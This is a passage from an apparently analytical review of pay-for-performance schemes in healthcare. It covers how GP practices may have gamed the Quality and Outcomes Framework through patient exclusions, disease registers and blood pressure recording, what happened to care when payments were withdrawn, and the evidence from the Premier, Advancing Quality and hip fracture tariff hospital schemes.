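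Doctors must also record a reason for excluding a patient. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* (2012), analysed data from 8,229 English practices for 2008/09. Roland reports that 40.6% of exclusions were logistical (nearly all because the patient was newly registered or newly diagnosed), 30.1% were refusals by the patient, and 26.3% rested on the doctor's clinical judgement. A practice has little room to cheat over a registration date but more over a refusal, because a doctor can offer a treatment in a way that encourages the patient to refuse it.

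### Comparing practices that stood to gain with those that did not

Gravelle and colleagues designed the best-known test for gaming, using data from the scheme's first two years on 916 Scottish practices and 65 ratio indicators. Excluding another patient earns a practice more money only if the practice is below the upper threshold. If practices exclude patients purely on medical grounds, being below the threshold should not affect how many they exclude.

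Gravelle and colleagues grouped practices by where they stood relative to the threshold in the first year, then compared their exclusions in the second. Grouping them by their second-year position would have been misleading, because excluding patients can itself lift a practice above the threshold, and practices above it that year did exclude more. The researchers adjusted for patients' age, illness, poverty and ethnicity, and for features of the practice. The incentive also grew between the two years, as the average price of a point rose from £70 to £124.60.

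Practices had missed the upper threshold in 14,384 of the 56,980 combinations of practice and indicator, and in these cases they excluded 8.55% of patients the following year. Gravelle and colleagues estimate that the practices would have excluded 7.25% if they had been above the threshold. The difference is 13 patients in every 1,000, or about 15% of the exclusions in these cases. Averaged over all combinations, including those where the practice had nothing to gain, it is about a third of a percentage point.

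The effect also appeared in comparisons of indicators within the same practice, which rules out any explanation that applies to the whole practice, such as an unusually poor list of patients. It ran in the expected direction on 60 of the 65 indicators but was statistically significant on only 36 of those.

This is good evidence that money affected exclusions, but weaker evidence of cheating. The data are counts for each practice, so nobody can identify individual improper exclusions from them. A practice that has just missed a target has a reason to check its list carefully, and may find patients it could properly have excluded the year before. A practice whose heart patients have many drug allergies would also miss the target one year and exclude more people the next, and comparing indicators within the practice would not rule out this explanation.

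Gravelle and colleagues also found that exclusions varied with features of the practice that should not affect whether a patient is suitable. Practices that had volunteered in the 1990s to manage their own budgets for hospital care and drugs excluded more patients, and so did practices with fewer local competitors. The economist Jed Friedman, in the World Bank's *Sifting through data to detect deliberate misreporting in pay-for-performance schemes*, thinks this test relies on the strong assumption that the data capture every relevant difference between patients. He accepts that some doctors deliberately misapplied the rules but calls the scale relatively slight.

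The same data contain evidence that practices did unpaid work. In the second year, practices above the upper threshold could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing any income.

Exclusions also rose when payers raised the targets. Roland describes a study of flu vaccination in which a higher target increased the exclusion rate by 0.26%, and by 0.5% among practices that had started the year further from the target. *Impact of 'Stretch' Targets for Cardiovascular Disease Management* (2015) evaluated a scheme in the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham that paid practices extra for exceeding the national thresholds. According to Roland, practices reached the higher targets largely by excluding more patients.

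GPs have told interviewers that they exclude patients at the end of the payment year to help reach unmet targets. This is the most direct evidence of a financial motive, but it does not show that the exclusions were wrong, because a patient who ignores a third invitation in February becomes eligible for exclusion only then.

### Choosing whom to list as having the disease

The denominator also depends on who is on the practice's disease register. The incentive to add or remove patients changes direction at the upper threshold, because payment is adjusted for how common the disease is. In the years Gravelle and colleagues studied, the value of a point rose with the square root of the share of patients on the register.

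Suppose the practice with 70 treated patients out of 100 leaves 10 untreated patients off its register instead of excluding them. Its score again rises to 77.8%, which earns 7.6 points. But its register is now 10% smaller, so each point is worth about 5% less, and the 7.6 points bring in what 7.2 would have before. The practice still gains on this indicator, though less than by exclusion, and the lower payment per point also applies to every other indicator for the same disease.

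A practice that has treated 95 of its 100 patients already earns all 10 points, so leaving patients off the register would only reduce the payment per point. If it adds five mild, untreated cases, its score falls to 95 out of 105, or 90.5%, which is still above the threshold. It keeps all 10 points, and each is worth about 2.5% more. American hospitals have a similar reason to record more diagnoses where payment depends on how ill their patients are.

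Practices above the upper threshold in the first year reported about 3.5% more patients with the disease in the second year than they would have reported below it, after adjustment for age, sex and local illness. This result is less certain than the one for exclusions, because the difference shrank to 1.6% and was no longer statistically significant when Gravelle and colleagues compared diseases within the same practice. The published version, Gravelle, Sutton and Ma's *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (2010), reports signs of gaming in exclusions both between and within practices, but in disease registers only between practices.

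One innocent explanation is that well-organised practices are likely to be good at both finding patients and treating them. For example, Scottish practices in a network that gave regular feedback on quality reported about 3% more disease. A longer register may even be a benefit of the scheme, if the extra patients have the disease and now get regular checks. A practice is gaming the scheme only if it lists patients who do not have the disease or leaves off patients who do.

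Researchers can remove the effect of exclusions by calculating achievement as a share of all patients on the register, as *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* (2008) did. This does not correct for patients the practice never added to the register.

### Blood pressure readings just below the target

A practice can also change the numerator. Suppose that on first measurement 70 of 100 patients are below the blood pressure target. A nurse measures the other 30 again and records the lower figure, and 10 of them now pass. The score rises to 80%, which earns 8 points. Repeating a high reading is sound medicine, because blood pressure varies from minute to minute. But nobody measured the first 70 again, and some of them would have gone over the target.

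Rounding can have a similar effect unintentionally. The target for heart disease patients was 150/90 or less, so a nurse who rounds to the nearest ten records an upper reading of 153 as 150, which is within the upper limit. Such rounding was common before practices were paid for meeting the target. *End-digit preference in blood pressure recordings of patients with ischaemic heart disease* (de Lusignan, Belsey and colleagues) examined 85,000 readings taken in England between 2001 and 2003. Of the upper readings, 64% ended in zero, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

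Rounding blood pressure readings to end in zero became much rarer over the following years. But diabetic patients' readings began to fall unusually often on the even number just below the payment target, such as 144 when the target is 145. The odds of this were 1.47 times as high as expected for the upper reading and 1.19 times as high for the lower one, though the second result could be chance.

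Staff may therefore have recorded borderline readings as slightly lower than they were, though not necessarily for money. *Are self reported telemonitored blood pressure readings affected by end digit preference* compared 1,068 patients who texted in their own readings with 199 whose monitors sent them automatically. A reading of 135/85 triggered an alert, and the patients who texted had 1.5 times the odds of reporting an upper figure of 134, even though they had no bonus to earn. People seem to prefer the good side of a threshold when a reading is close to it, and a payment target gives every doctor and nurse such a threshold.

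### Checking whether exclusions were justified

Counts and clusters cannot show whether a particular patient should have had the treatment. A 2016 study by Kontopantelis and colleagues, which Roland discusses, came closer by following individual patients. Patients whom doctors excluded on clinical grounds were 37% more likely to die over the next year than patients who stayed in the scheme, and those who had refused care were 20% more likely. It is unclear from the study whether doctors were rightly sparing dying patients pointless treatment or patients died sooner for lack of treatment. Exclusion on clinical grounds was far more common among people with several diseases, which makes the first explanation plausible. Guidelines written for one disease at a time are also least reliable for this group.

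More than half of the patients excluded from the blood pressure target for diabetes had met it by the end of the year. Excluding a patient who meets the target cannot raise a practice's score, so many of these exclusions gained the practice nothing, whatever the doctor intended.

The NHS mostly trusted what doctors reported. According to *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care*, local health bodies monitored each practice's exclusion rate and had to verify data that looked unusually high or low. Roland calls the inspection light-touch and wants closer scrutiny of practices whose rates stay high.

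A payer would learn more by reading the notes. In an American study, *Exceptions to Outpatient Quality Measures for Coronary Artery Disease*, reviewers read 538 records in which software had found a reason not to give a recommended heart drug, and agreed with the reason in 92.6% of cases. They also read 592 records that the software had counted as failures of care. In 74.6% of these they found either a prescription or a valid reason for not prescribing that the software had missed. The practices were a convenience sample, and the study did not cover British GPs, but it suggests that a system without exclusions would have penalised many doctors for correct decisions. Friedman adds that audits seem to deter misreporting better when providers cannot predict what will trigger one.

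## What happened when QOF payments stopped

Practices would keep doing annual checks after the payments ended if the QOF had made them routine, but the entries would stop if practices had mostly filled in records for the money. Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2014), in *Withdrawing performance indicators*, cite a discouraging case from California, where the health organisation Kaiser Permanente stopped incentive payments for diabetic eye screening and cervical screening. Screening rates then fell by 3.1% and 1.6% a year, and these losses were larger than the gains made while the payments lasted.

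### The removals of 2006 and 2011

The NHS dropped three clinical indicators from the QOF in April 2006 and eight in April 2011, and its central database stopped tracking them. Kontopantelis and colleagues reconstructed the figures for 2004/05 to 2011/12 from the electronic records of 644 practices with 13.8 million patients, and could do so reliably for eight of the eleven indicators. They kept excluded patients in the denominator so that changes in exception reporting could not distort the results.

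Two of the eight payments ended in 2006. One paid for flu vaccination of asthma patients, which new research had called into question. The other paid for blood tests in patients taking lithium, a drug for severe mood disorders. The six that ended in 2011 paid for checks of blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar in patients with heart disease, diabetes or stroke. Practices had scored above 85% on these from the scheme's first year, and the NHS judged that scores had reached a ceiling.

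Performance changed very little after the payments stopped. A year after the 2011 removals, five of the six indicators were at the levels their earlier trends predicted. Cholesterol testing in heart disease was 1.2 percentage points below its trend, which is two or three patients in an average practice. Six years after the 2006 removals, flu vaccination was 0.7 points lower, after adjustment for changes in the sample, and lithium testing had not changed significantly. Kontopantelis and colleagues concluded that payers could move money from old indicators to new ones without much loss, but warned against applying this to every kind of care.

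In 2011 the NHS stopped paying practices to measure diabetic patients' blood pressure but still paid them to control it. A missing reading counted as a missed target, so a practice that stopped measuring would have lost money, which explains the 2011 result. The 2011 removals therefore mostly tested whether practices would keep measuring after losing one of two payments that depended on the same reading.

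The 2006 results are harder to explain away. Practices received no other payment based on age or illness for vaccinating about two-thirds of the asthma patients, yet vaccination held steady. The NHS kept paying practices to hold lithium levels within the safe range, but it cut the maximum an average practice could earn from lithium patients from £1,018 to £255 and raised the score needed for full payment from 70% to 90%. Testing still rose slightly. Too much lithium is poisonous, so doctors have a strong reason to test for it even without payment.

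### The English removals of 2014

In 2014 the NHS removed 40 indicators worth 35% of the scheme's payments, according to *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of pay-for-performance in primary care in the UK* (Pandya, Doran and colleagues, 2018). Most of the money went into capitation, so practices as a group kept most of the income but no longer had to meet those targets to get it.

*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 of the indicators that the NHS stopped paying for with 6 that it still paid for. The study used interrupted time series analysis of records from 2010 to 2017, covering 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. In the first year after payments stopped, performance on all 12 indicators fell below its previous trend, while performance on the other 6 hardly changed.

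Pulse's *GP quality of care declined after QOF incentives were removed, study claims* reports first-year falls ranging from 5.8 points for recording whether adults smoked to 62.3 points for recording lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure. All 12 indicators were still significantly below trend after three years.

The NHS stopped paying for some checks on people with serious mental illness and kept paying for others. Guthrie (2018), in *Where next for the Quality and Outcomes Framework?*, reports that recording of blood sugar tests and body mass index fell by 30%. Recording of blood pressure and alcohol consumption, which the NHS still paid for, did not change. A general decline in these patients' care would have affected all four.

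Cholesterol payments for patients with heart disease show why the 2014 removals had effects that the earlier ones did not. In 2011 the NHS stopped paying for cholesterol tests but kept paying for cholesterol control, and testing fell by 1.2 percentage points. In 2014 it stopped paying for control as well, and the share of patients with controlled cholesterol fell by 10.7 percentage points within a year.

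### The end of the scheme in Scotland

Scotland abolished the whole QOF in April 2016 to reduce paperwork and give GPs more time for patients. It moved the money into capitation, so a loss of income cannot easily explain the changes that followed. Scotland kept collecting figures on some indicators for three more years, and Morales and colleagues compared them with those for England, where payment continued.

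At the start, the data covered 979 Scottish practices with 5.6 million patients and 7,921 English practices with 56 million. Both countries had paid for all 16 indicators, which comprised 2 complex processes, 9 intermediate outcomes and 5 treatments. Each indicator was measured once a year, three times before the abolition and three times after. After one year, 12 of the 16 were significantly worse in Scotland than the comparison with England predicted, and after three years 10 were. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points.

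| Indicator | How the result enters the record | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Staff tick a box | −31.0 | −40.2 |
| Foot examination in diabetes | Staff tick a box | −13.8 | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure at or below 150/90, patients with high blood pressure | Staff enter a reading | −10.5 | −13.7 |
| Blood pressure at or below 150/90, diabetes | Staff enter a reading | −6.2 | −10.4 |
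| Blood sugar below the loosest of three limits, diabetes | Laboratory result arrives automatically | −3.2 | −5.0 |
| Drugs against blood clots, heart disease | Electronic prescription | −0.8 | −1.4 |

The change in the last row was not statistically significant, and neither were the changes in the four flu vaccination indicators at three years. The flu results are consistent with the steady vaccination of asthma patients after 2006.

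The comparison with England makes it unlikely that a UK-wide change caused the falls. Three yearly readings are few for estimating a trend, but the Scottish figures were nearly flat or falling slightly before 2016, and random variation is small in data on millions of people. The share of Scottish patients with serious mental illness who had a care plan on record fell from 64.9% in 2013–14 to 24.3% in 2018–19. The 16 indicators were only 30% of the clinical indicators Scotland had been using, and they disproportionately cover heart disease and diabetes.

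### How large the losses were

Ho and colleagues also collected results for 31 withdrawn indicators, most of them from the studies of 2014 and 2016. The median indicator was 10.7 points below its trend one year after payment stopped and 12.8 points below after three years. The median loss at three years was 46.1 points for complex processes, 18.0 for simple ones, 12.7 for intermediate outcomes and 2.8 for treatments. An indicator's score before withdrawal did not predict how far it fell.

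These losses are not directly comparable with the median gains of 6.1 and 0.7 points from introducing payment, which look much smaller, because the two sets of indicators differ. The withdrawn set includes items, such as advice before pregnancy for women with epilepsy, that doctors did not routinely record before the QOF, so nobody could measure a gain for them.

Ho and colleagues therefore also compared 14 groups of the same or similar indicators with results for both the introduction and the withdrawal of payment. Introducing payment raised the median indicator by 3.8 points at one year and 1.4 at three years. Withdrawing it lowered the median by 3.9 points at both times, about the same as the gain at one year and more than the gain at three.

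Ho and colleagues suggest that the loss at three years was larger than the gain because payment may have weakened practices' own motivation to maintain quality (crowding out). Alternatively, the 1.4-point gain may be an underestimate, because the improvement before 2004 might have slowed even without payment. Scores were steady before withdrawal, so the 3.9-point loss does not have this problem and is probably the better guide to what the payments were sustaining.

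The comparison with England cannot show whether crowding out occurred, because English doctors were still being paid. The closest thing to a test is a separate English payment for screening patients for problem drinking, described by Morales and colleagues. It produced no measurable benefit when it began in 2008, and after it ended in 2015 screening fell below its 2008 level. This fall is consistent with crowding out, but practices may also have taken the end of the payment as a sign that the NHS no longer considered screening important.

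### Less care, less recording or fewer needless tests

A fall in recorded quality could mean that patients got less care, that staff stopped writing down care they still gave, or that doctors dropped annual checks that patients did not need. The British Medical Association (BMA) offered the second and third explanations after the 2014 removals. Andrew Green, of its GP committee, told Pulse that the number of patients who had eye screening or convulsions would not have changed just because fewer records mentioned them. He also said that nobody had ever proved the case for doing the checks every year, and gave the example of cholesterol tests for diabetic patients whose treatment was working.

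Green is surely right about some indicators. One of the 12 was the share of epilepsy patients recorded as seizure-free, and ending a payment is very unlikely to have caused seizures. The 62.3-point fall for lifestyle advice is also more likely to have happened because practices stopped recording the advice than because they stopped giving it. After 2004, recorded advice on smoking had risen much faster than the advice patients remembered, which suggests that recording also changed more than care did when the payments began.

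Practices did fewer laboratory tests after the payments stopped. Changes in recording cannot explain the fall, because results go into the record automatically. Testing of thyroid function in patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points in the first year and was still 9.2 points below trend after three years. Blood sugar testing in people with serious mental illness was 37.5 points below trend after three years.

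Some of those tests may have been unnecessary. Suppose a practice tests every thyroid patient once a year, then moves a third of them to a test every 18 months. At any time, only two-thirds of the patients who were moved will have had a test in the past 12 months, so the practice's score falls from 100% to about 89%. A modest and perhaps sensible change like this could produce nearly all of the fall in thyroid testing.

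The same explanation does not work well for blood sugar tests in serious mental illness. Even if every patient had previously been tested yearly, a fall of 37.5 points would mean that the average gap between tests had grown to about 19 months. A change that large across a whole group of patients does not look like "personalisation of care", which is how Green described the declines. Some drugs for psychosis raise the risk of diabetes, so a missed test could matter for these patients. On this indicator, less care seems the most likely explanation.

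Among Scottish patients with diabetes, blood sugar control at the loosest limit fell by 5.0 points in three years, while blood pressure control fell by 10.4. If many patients had stopped coming for checks, missing results should have lowered both scores by similar amounts. But staff can type a blood pressure reading into the free text of the notes, where the software does not count it, and they cannot do this with a laboratory result. This suggests that a good part of the fall in blood pressure control was a change in recording. Some of it could still be real, because a nurse can also skip the measurement. Morales and colleagues recommend collecting figures on prescriptions for blood pressure drugs, which would help to settle this.

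Treatment changed least. Prescriptions are reliably in the record because nearly all are electronic, and patients with heart disease kept getting drugs to prevent blood clots at almost the same rate. Morales and colleagues conclude that the withdrawal probably had small negative effects on care itself. Pulse reported that the BMA urged "considerable caution" because the Scottish study could not definitively separate care from recording. That caution is fair for blood pressure and care plans, but less so for the English laboratory tests. The studies did not track heart attacks, strokes or deaths, so they cannot show whether anyone's health suffered.

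### Whether the scheme was worth its cost

Pandya and colleagues simulated the 27 million people in the UK aged 40 to 74 to estimate what the NHS would gain by continuing the QOF rather than ending it. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year of full health counts as one and a year of illness as less.

They based the benefit on the estimate by Ryan's group of 3.7 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people, which was not statistically significant. They assumed that all these deaths would have been among people with heart or circulatory disease, and that the scheme prevented 1.63 non-fatal events, such as heart attacks, for every death it prevented. That ratio came from trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs. They based the cost on average payments over the first seven years, about £1.4 billion a year.

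In the model, continuing the scheme yielded about 350,000 more QALYs over the cohort's lifetime and cost £17.3 billion more, or £49,362 per QALY. The official guideline for NHS treatments is £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Because the scheme's effect on deaths was uncertain, Pandya and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times with different values for it. The scheme cost less than £30,000 per QALY in 18% of the runs.

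The result depends on the NHS saving the incentive payments when the scheme ends, as Pandya and colleagues acknowledge. Scotland did not save them, because practices kept the funding. Compared with what Scotland did, continuing the QOF requires no extra payments, so even a small health benefit would justify it unless running the scheme cost more than that benefit was worth. The model left out the running cost, which would count against the QOF whether or not the payments were saved.

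The scheme has also become cheaper. If its benefit stayed the same, the QOF would meet the £30,000 limit at payments of about £890 million a year for the whole UK. England has roughly five-sixths of the population, so its share would be about £750 million. According to Srai's *General practice characteristics associated with pay for performance*, NHS England spent £769 million on the QOF in 2022/23, around 8% of practice income. This is slightly above £750 million, but below it after adjusting for inflation, since the model uses 2016 prices. But nobody has shown that the smaller scheme prevents as many deaths as the model assumes for the original one.

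### Keeping a smaller scheme

In an editorial published with Ho and colleagues' review, Azeem Majeed, a professor of primary care, argues for reforming the QOF rather than abolishing it. He accepts that the early gains did not always last and may not have reflected better care. Imperial College London's *The future of the NHS GP Quality and Outcomes Framework in England* (2025) summarises his proposal to keep the indicators for early detection and management of long-term conditions and drop the less useful or more bureaucratic ones. According to BMJ Group's *Financial incentives alone are no magic bullet to improve quality, say researchers*, the editorial calls an effective QOF "essential" for reducing health inequalities and improving health outcomes.

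Bruce Guthrie, a GP and professor who worked on the review and on the 2014 and 2016 studies, argued against the scheme in 2018. He said that small gains that disappear when payments stop are a poor return on so much money. He also thinks the scheme measures the wrong thing for an ageing population. Each indicator concerns one disease, but the patients who most need better care are frail or have several diseases at once, and a single practice has too few patients of any one kind to measure their care reliably. In a Pulse survey in October 2017, almost half of the GPs wanted the scheme scrapped.

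Majeed can cite the withdrawal studies for what falls when payment stops, and Guthrie can cite them to argue that ten years of payment failed to make the work routine. The evidence seems to favour Majeed on checks that a laboratory can confirm and that some patients miss without a prompt, such as blood sugar tests in serious mental illness. It gives little reason to pay practices for ticking a box to say they gave advice. There is much less evidence for the editorial's larger claim about health outcomes.

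Critics of QOF do not expect the NHS to save the money by ending the scheme. In Pulse's *Paying GPs for performance does not bring lasting clinical improvements, finds study*, Guthrie says that practices would collapse without the £700 million a year, which has become part of their core income. The choice is therefore what conditions to attach to the money. Guthrie prefers to pay practices for taking part in improvement work, alongside training and shared learning, although Ho and colleagues note that this approach still needs evaluation.

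NHS England froze about a third of the QOF indicators in 2023/24 and 2024/25, paying practices for them regardless of their scores. In 2025 it abolished them and moved the funding to capitation and other payments, as it had in 2014. Researchers could use these removals to test the earlier findings, but only if someone keeps collecting the data. The NHS did not collect it centrally after the removals in 2006 and 2011.

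## Hospital bonuses: Premier in the United States, Advancing Quality and the hip fracture tariff in England

The QOF covered the whole of the UK at once, so researchers had little to compare it with. Hospital schemes have usually included some hospitals and not others, which makes their effects easier to estimate. Many hospital patients are also so ill that researchers can judge a scheme by deaths within a month of admission, rather than by what staff recorded.

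### Premier's contest among volunteers

In 2003 the agency that runs Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration. The agency ran it with Premier Inc., a nationwide organisation of not-for-profit hospitals. The American death rates that Naci and Soumerai compared came from this scheme. Premier invited 421 hospitals, all subscribers to its quality reporting service, and 255 completed the first three years.

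The scheme covered heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, coronary bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacement. Medicare scored hospitals mostly on process measures, such as the timing of antibiotics, and on a few outcomes, such as survival at 30 days. *Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance* (Irshad, Janko and Koshy, 2013) reports that the top tenth of hospitals received a yearly bonus of 2% of their Medicare payments and the next tenth received 1%. According to California Healthline's *Study: Improvements From Pay-for-Performance Small, Costly*, 115 hospitals shared $8.7 million in the second year. That is an average of about $76,000 each, a small sum for a hospital.

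In early 2007, according to Patient Care Online, a Premier press release credited the hospitals in the scheme with improving overall quality by 11.8% and saving the lives of 1,284 heart attack patients. The *New England Journal of Medicine* responded by publishing a few days early a study in which Lindenauer and colleagues compared 207 of the bonus hospitals with 406 that published their quality scores but could not earn a bonus.

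Over two years the bonus hospitals improved more on every combined measure, by 2.6% to 4.1% after adjustment for starting scores and other differences between the hospitals. The press release and the study did not use identical measures, but the gap between the announced improvement of 11.8% and the bonus hospitals' advantage of about 3% suggests that most of the improvement was also happening in hospitals that could not earn a bonus.

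Among the bonus hospitals, those that started in the lowest fifth improved by 16.1% and those in the highest fifth by 1.9%. Medicare paid bonuses by rank, so most of the money went to the hospitals with the least room to improve, and a hospital that rose from the bottom to the middle earned nothing.

### Deaths at the Premier hospitals

In a 2012 study, Jha and colleagues compared 252 Premier hospitals with 3,363 that only published their results, using Medicare records of more than 6 million patients from 2003 to 2009. Deaths within 30 days fell at almost the same rate in both groups, as Naci and Soumerai's figures showed.

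According to Irshad and colleagues, Jha's group found no significant difference for the conditions combined or for any one of them, and no extra benefit in hospitals that started with poor results. The death rate after bypass surgery was, if anything, higher at the Premier hospitals by the end, at 4.12% compared with 3.34%. A 2009 study by Ryan, listed in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, had reached the same conclusion for the years to 2006.

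PNHP, a group that campaigns for a single public insurer, quotes Jha's paper in its post *Another P4P dud*. The quoted passages add that the early gains in process measures had mostly disappeared after five years, and deaths that counted towards the bonus fell no faster than deaths that did not.

The Premier hospitals volunteered, but that probably does not explain the null result. About 90% of them were private non-profits, compared with 61% of the other hospitals, and all the Premier hospitals already paid for a service that tracked their quality. Such hospitals would probably improve faster than the rest even without a bonus. But they may also have made the easy improvements before 2003, which would have left less room for the bonus to have an effect.

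The other hospitals also had incentives. They published their results, and Irshad and colleagues report that by 2006 about 80% of the contracts of American managed-care plans included a bonus or penalty for performance. Jha's study therefore measures the effect of adding a small Medicare bonus to public reporting and other payers' schemes, not the effect of a bonus in a hospital with neither.

Arnold Epstein, one of Jha's co-authors, told the Harvard School of Public Health (2012) that the incentives were too small and that patient outcomes had not been the main target. An earlier study by Werner and others found larger process gains in hospitals that could earn larger bonuses, but Jha's group found no greater effect on deaths in those hospitals. The bonuses varied only within a narrow range, so this result does not rule out an effect from much larger ones. By 2012 Congress had required Medicare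 to extend a similar model to nearly all American hospitals.

### Advancing Quality in north-west England

The NHS in north-west England, a region of 6.8 million people, copied the scheme in October 2008 under the name Advancing Quality. Premier Inc. helped design it, and it covered the same five areas of care. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives on the Outcomes* lists 25 process measures and 3 outcome measures. All 24 eligible hospitals joined, so this time the participants were not just the region's keenest hospitals.

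Advancing Quality was more generous than the American scheme. In the first year, hospitals in the top quarter earned a 4% bonus and those in the next quarter 2%, so half of the hospitals in each ranking earned a bonus. For the next six months, hospitals could also earn a bonus by passing a fixed threshold or improving a great deal. According to *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies*, the money went to the clinical teams whose performance had earned it.

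*Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England* (Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues, 2012) compared 30-day in-hospital death rates for pneumonia, heart failure and heart attack in the 18 months before the scheme and the first 18 months after it began. The death rate fell from 21.9% to 20.1% in the north-west and from 20.2% to 19.3% in the rest of England, so it fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the north-west.

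Sutton and colleagues repeated the comparison for six conditions that the scheme did not cover and subtracted that result from the first. This triple difference is meant to remove the effect of anything else that changed in the region's hospitals at the time. It raised the estimate to 1.3 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 2.1), or 890 fewer deaths in 18 months. The fall was largest for pneumonia, at 1.9 points. It was 0.6 points each for heart attack and heart failure, and neither was statistically significant.

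The difference between the 0.9 and 1.3 estimates implies that deaths from conditions not covered by the bonuses fell about 0.4 points less in the north-west than elsewhere. That gap could easily be chance. But if it arose because staff had moved their attention to the paid conditions, the triple difference counts harm to some patients as a benefit to others. The simpler comparison gives about 600 deaths avoided.

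The scheme would be good value whether it avoided 890 deaths or 600. McDonald, Boaden and colleagues (2015), in *A qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the Advancing Quality pay-for-performance programme*, put its total cost over the 18 months at £13 million, including £5 million in bonuses and more than £7 million in running costs. They estimated a gain of 6,700 QALYs, which works out at about £2,000 each. With 600 deaths avoided, the cost would be about £3,000 per QALY, still far below the NHS limit of £20,000 to £30,000.

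### Why the scheme worked better at first than Premier's

Sutton and colleagues point to the larger bonuses and to the greater investment that English hospitals made in improving care. McDonald and colleagues, who conducted 391 interviews and observed 52 meetings and events in the first three years, found that hospitals used this investment to hire staff, particularly specialist nurses who followed patients through the hospital and filled gaps in their care. Although the hospitals were competing for bonuses, their staff met regularly to compare methods and share what they knew.

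The measured processes probably saved few lives. Some were associated with lower death rates, but the effects McDonald and colleagues calculated were too large to be clinically plausible. More likely, hospitals with better scores were also improving care that no indicator covered. If so, the extra nurses and the attention of senior managers may have mattered more than the 25 items on the list. A payer could perhaps have funded these directly, without a contest.

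Most of this effort did not become routine. McDonald and colleagues found that a few dedicated people kept the scheme going by reminding other staff and chasing missing data, and that many hospital staff did not know the scheme existed. Recording also remained a problem because the scheme's data were not part of the hospitals' electronic records.

### How the early advantage disappeared

Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England*, extended the comparison by two years and analysed 1.8 million admissions at the 24 hospitals and 137 others. Deaths from the conditions covered by the scheme kept falling in the north-west, but now fell faster elsewhere. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last column also adjusts for other differences, so it does not always equal the gap between the other two columns.

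| Deaths from the three paid conditions | North-west | Rest of England | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From before the scheme to its first 18 months | −1.8 | −0.9 | 0.9 in favour of the north-west |
| From the first 18 months to the next 24 | −1.8 | −2.3 | 0.7 in favour of the rest |

Over the full 42 months, the north-west's advantage was 0.1 points and no longer statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.6 points in the scheme's favour to 0.3 points against it.

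The NHS changed the rules between the two periods, replacing the contest after the first 18 months with penalties for hospitals that missed set benchmarks. This may have weakened the incentive. McDonald and colleagues doubt it, because the hospitals' scores on the process measures kept rising. But they had no such scores for other hospitals, so they cannot tell whether the rise was unusual.

They also considered whether other regions had copied the scheme. Its early success was well known in the NHS, and two other regions adopted versions of its incentives. If comparison hospitals copied what worked in the north-west, the gap in deaths would shrink even if the scheme was still saving lives. Deaths fell more in those two regions than in the other comparison regions, but the difference was statistically significant only for heart attack. The rest of England had caught up mainly on pneumonia,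 so copying explains little of the change.

Another form of spillover may have happened inside the north-west hospitals. Between the two periods, the death rate from conditions the scheme did not cover fell by 1.2 points more there than elsewhere. The largest falls were among patients whose specialists also treated the paid conditions, as one would expect if better habits had passed from one group of patients to another. But it is hard to see why the benefit should have grown among patients the scheme did not cover just as it was shrinking among those it did. McDonald and colleagues call the evidence for both forms of spillover modest, and accept that the early gains may not have lasted.

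Judging by most of the numbers, the north-west seems to have improved pneumonia care a little sooner than the rest of the country, which then matched it. Similarly, payment under the QOF seems mostly to have brought forward gains that were already under way. Even the early gain is uncertain, because it depends on the method of analysis. O'Neill and colleagues, whose work on hip fractures is discussed below, cite a re-analysis of Advancing Quality with synthetic controls as a case in which the choice of method changed the conclusion about the policy.

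### The hip fracture tariff

In April 2010, England tried a different kind of hospital payment for broken hips. More than 70,000 people a year break a hip in the UK, according to *Inequalities in use of total hip arthroplasty for hip fracture*, and most are old and have other illnesses. *Hip fracture systems* reports that junior surgeons and junior anaesthetists in English hospitals often used to operate on these patients in emergency sessions with little support, and that staff tended to blame complications on the patients' poor health.

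Two specialist societies, one of orthopaedic surgeons and one of geriatricians, set out to change this. In 2004 they established the National Hip Fracture Database, an audit of hospital care, and they published joint guidance on what that care should be. The NHS then added money through a best practice tariff. A hospital receives a basic payment for every hip fracture and a further sum for each patient whose care meets a set of conditions, including surgery within 36 hours of arrival and treatment by a team with a geriatrician. If the hospital misses one condition, it loses the whole extra payment for that patient.

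The extra payment began at £445 a patient. By 2011/12 it made up 14% of what hospitals received for hip fracture care, according to *A comparison of methods for health policy evaluation with controlled pre‐post designs* (O'Neill, Kreif and colleagues, 2020). Premier offered only 1 or 2%. Hospitals still often failed to meet the conditions. *Achieving hip fracture surgery within 36 hours* reports that 71.4% of patients nationally had surgery in time, and puts the payments hospitals lost on this condition at £15.9 million.

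### England compared with Scotland

In 2019 Metcalfe and colleagues compared about 1.04 million hip fracture patients in England with 117,000 in Scotland, which did not introduce the tariff. After 2010, the share of patients who died within 30 days fell by 1.7 percentage points more in England than in Scotland (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.0), and the share who died within a year fell by 1.9 points more. They calculate that this amounts to 7,600 fewer deaths between 2010 and 2016. Patients in England also had their operations sooner and went home earlier, and readmissions stopped rising.

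This is the largest reported effect on deaths for the schemes covered so far, but the comparison has weaknesses. English death rates were already falling. The arthroplasty paper cites a drop from 10.9% in 2007 to 8.5% in 2011, and the tariff existed for less than half of that period. The audit and the guidance covered the same years, so comparing England with Scotland cannot separate their effects from the effect of the money. Scotland is also only one country, with about a ninth as many patients, and any other change in either health service after 2010 would look like an effect of the tariff.

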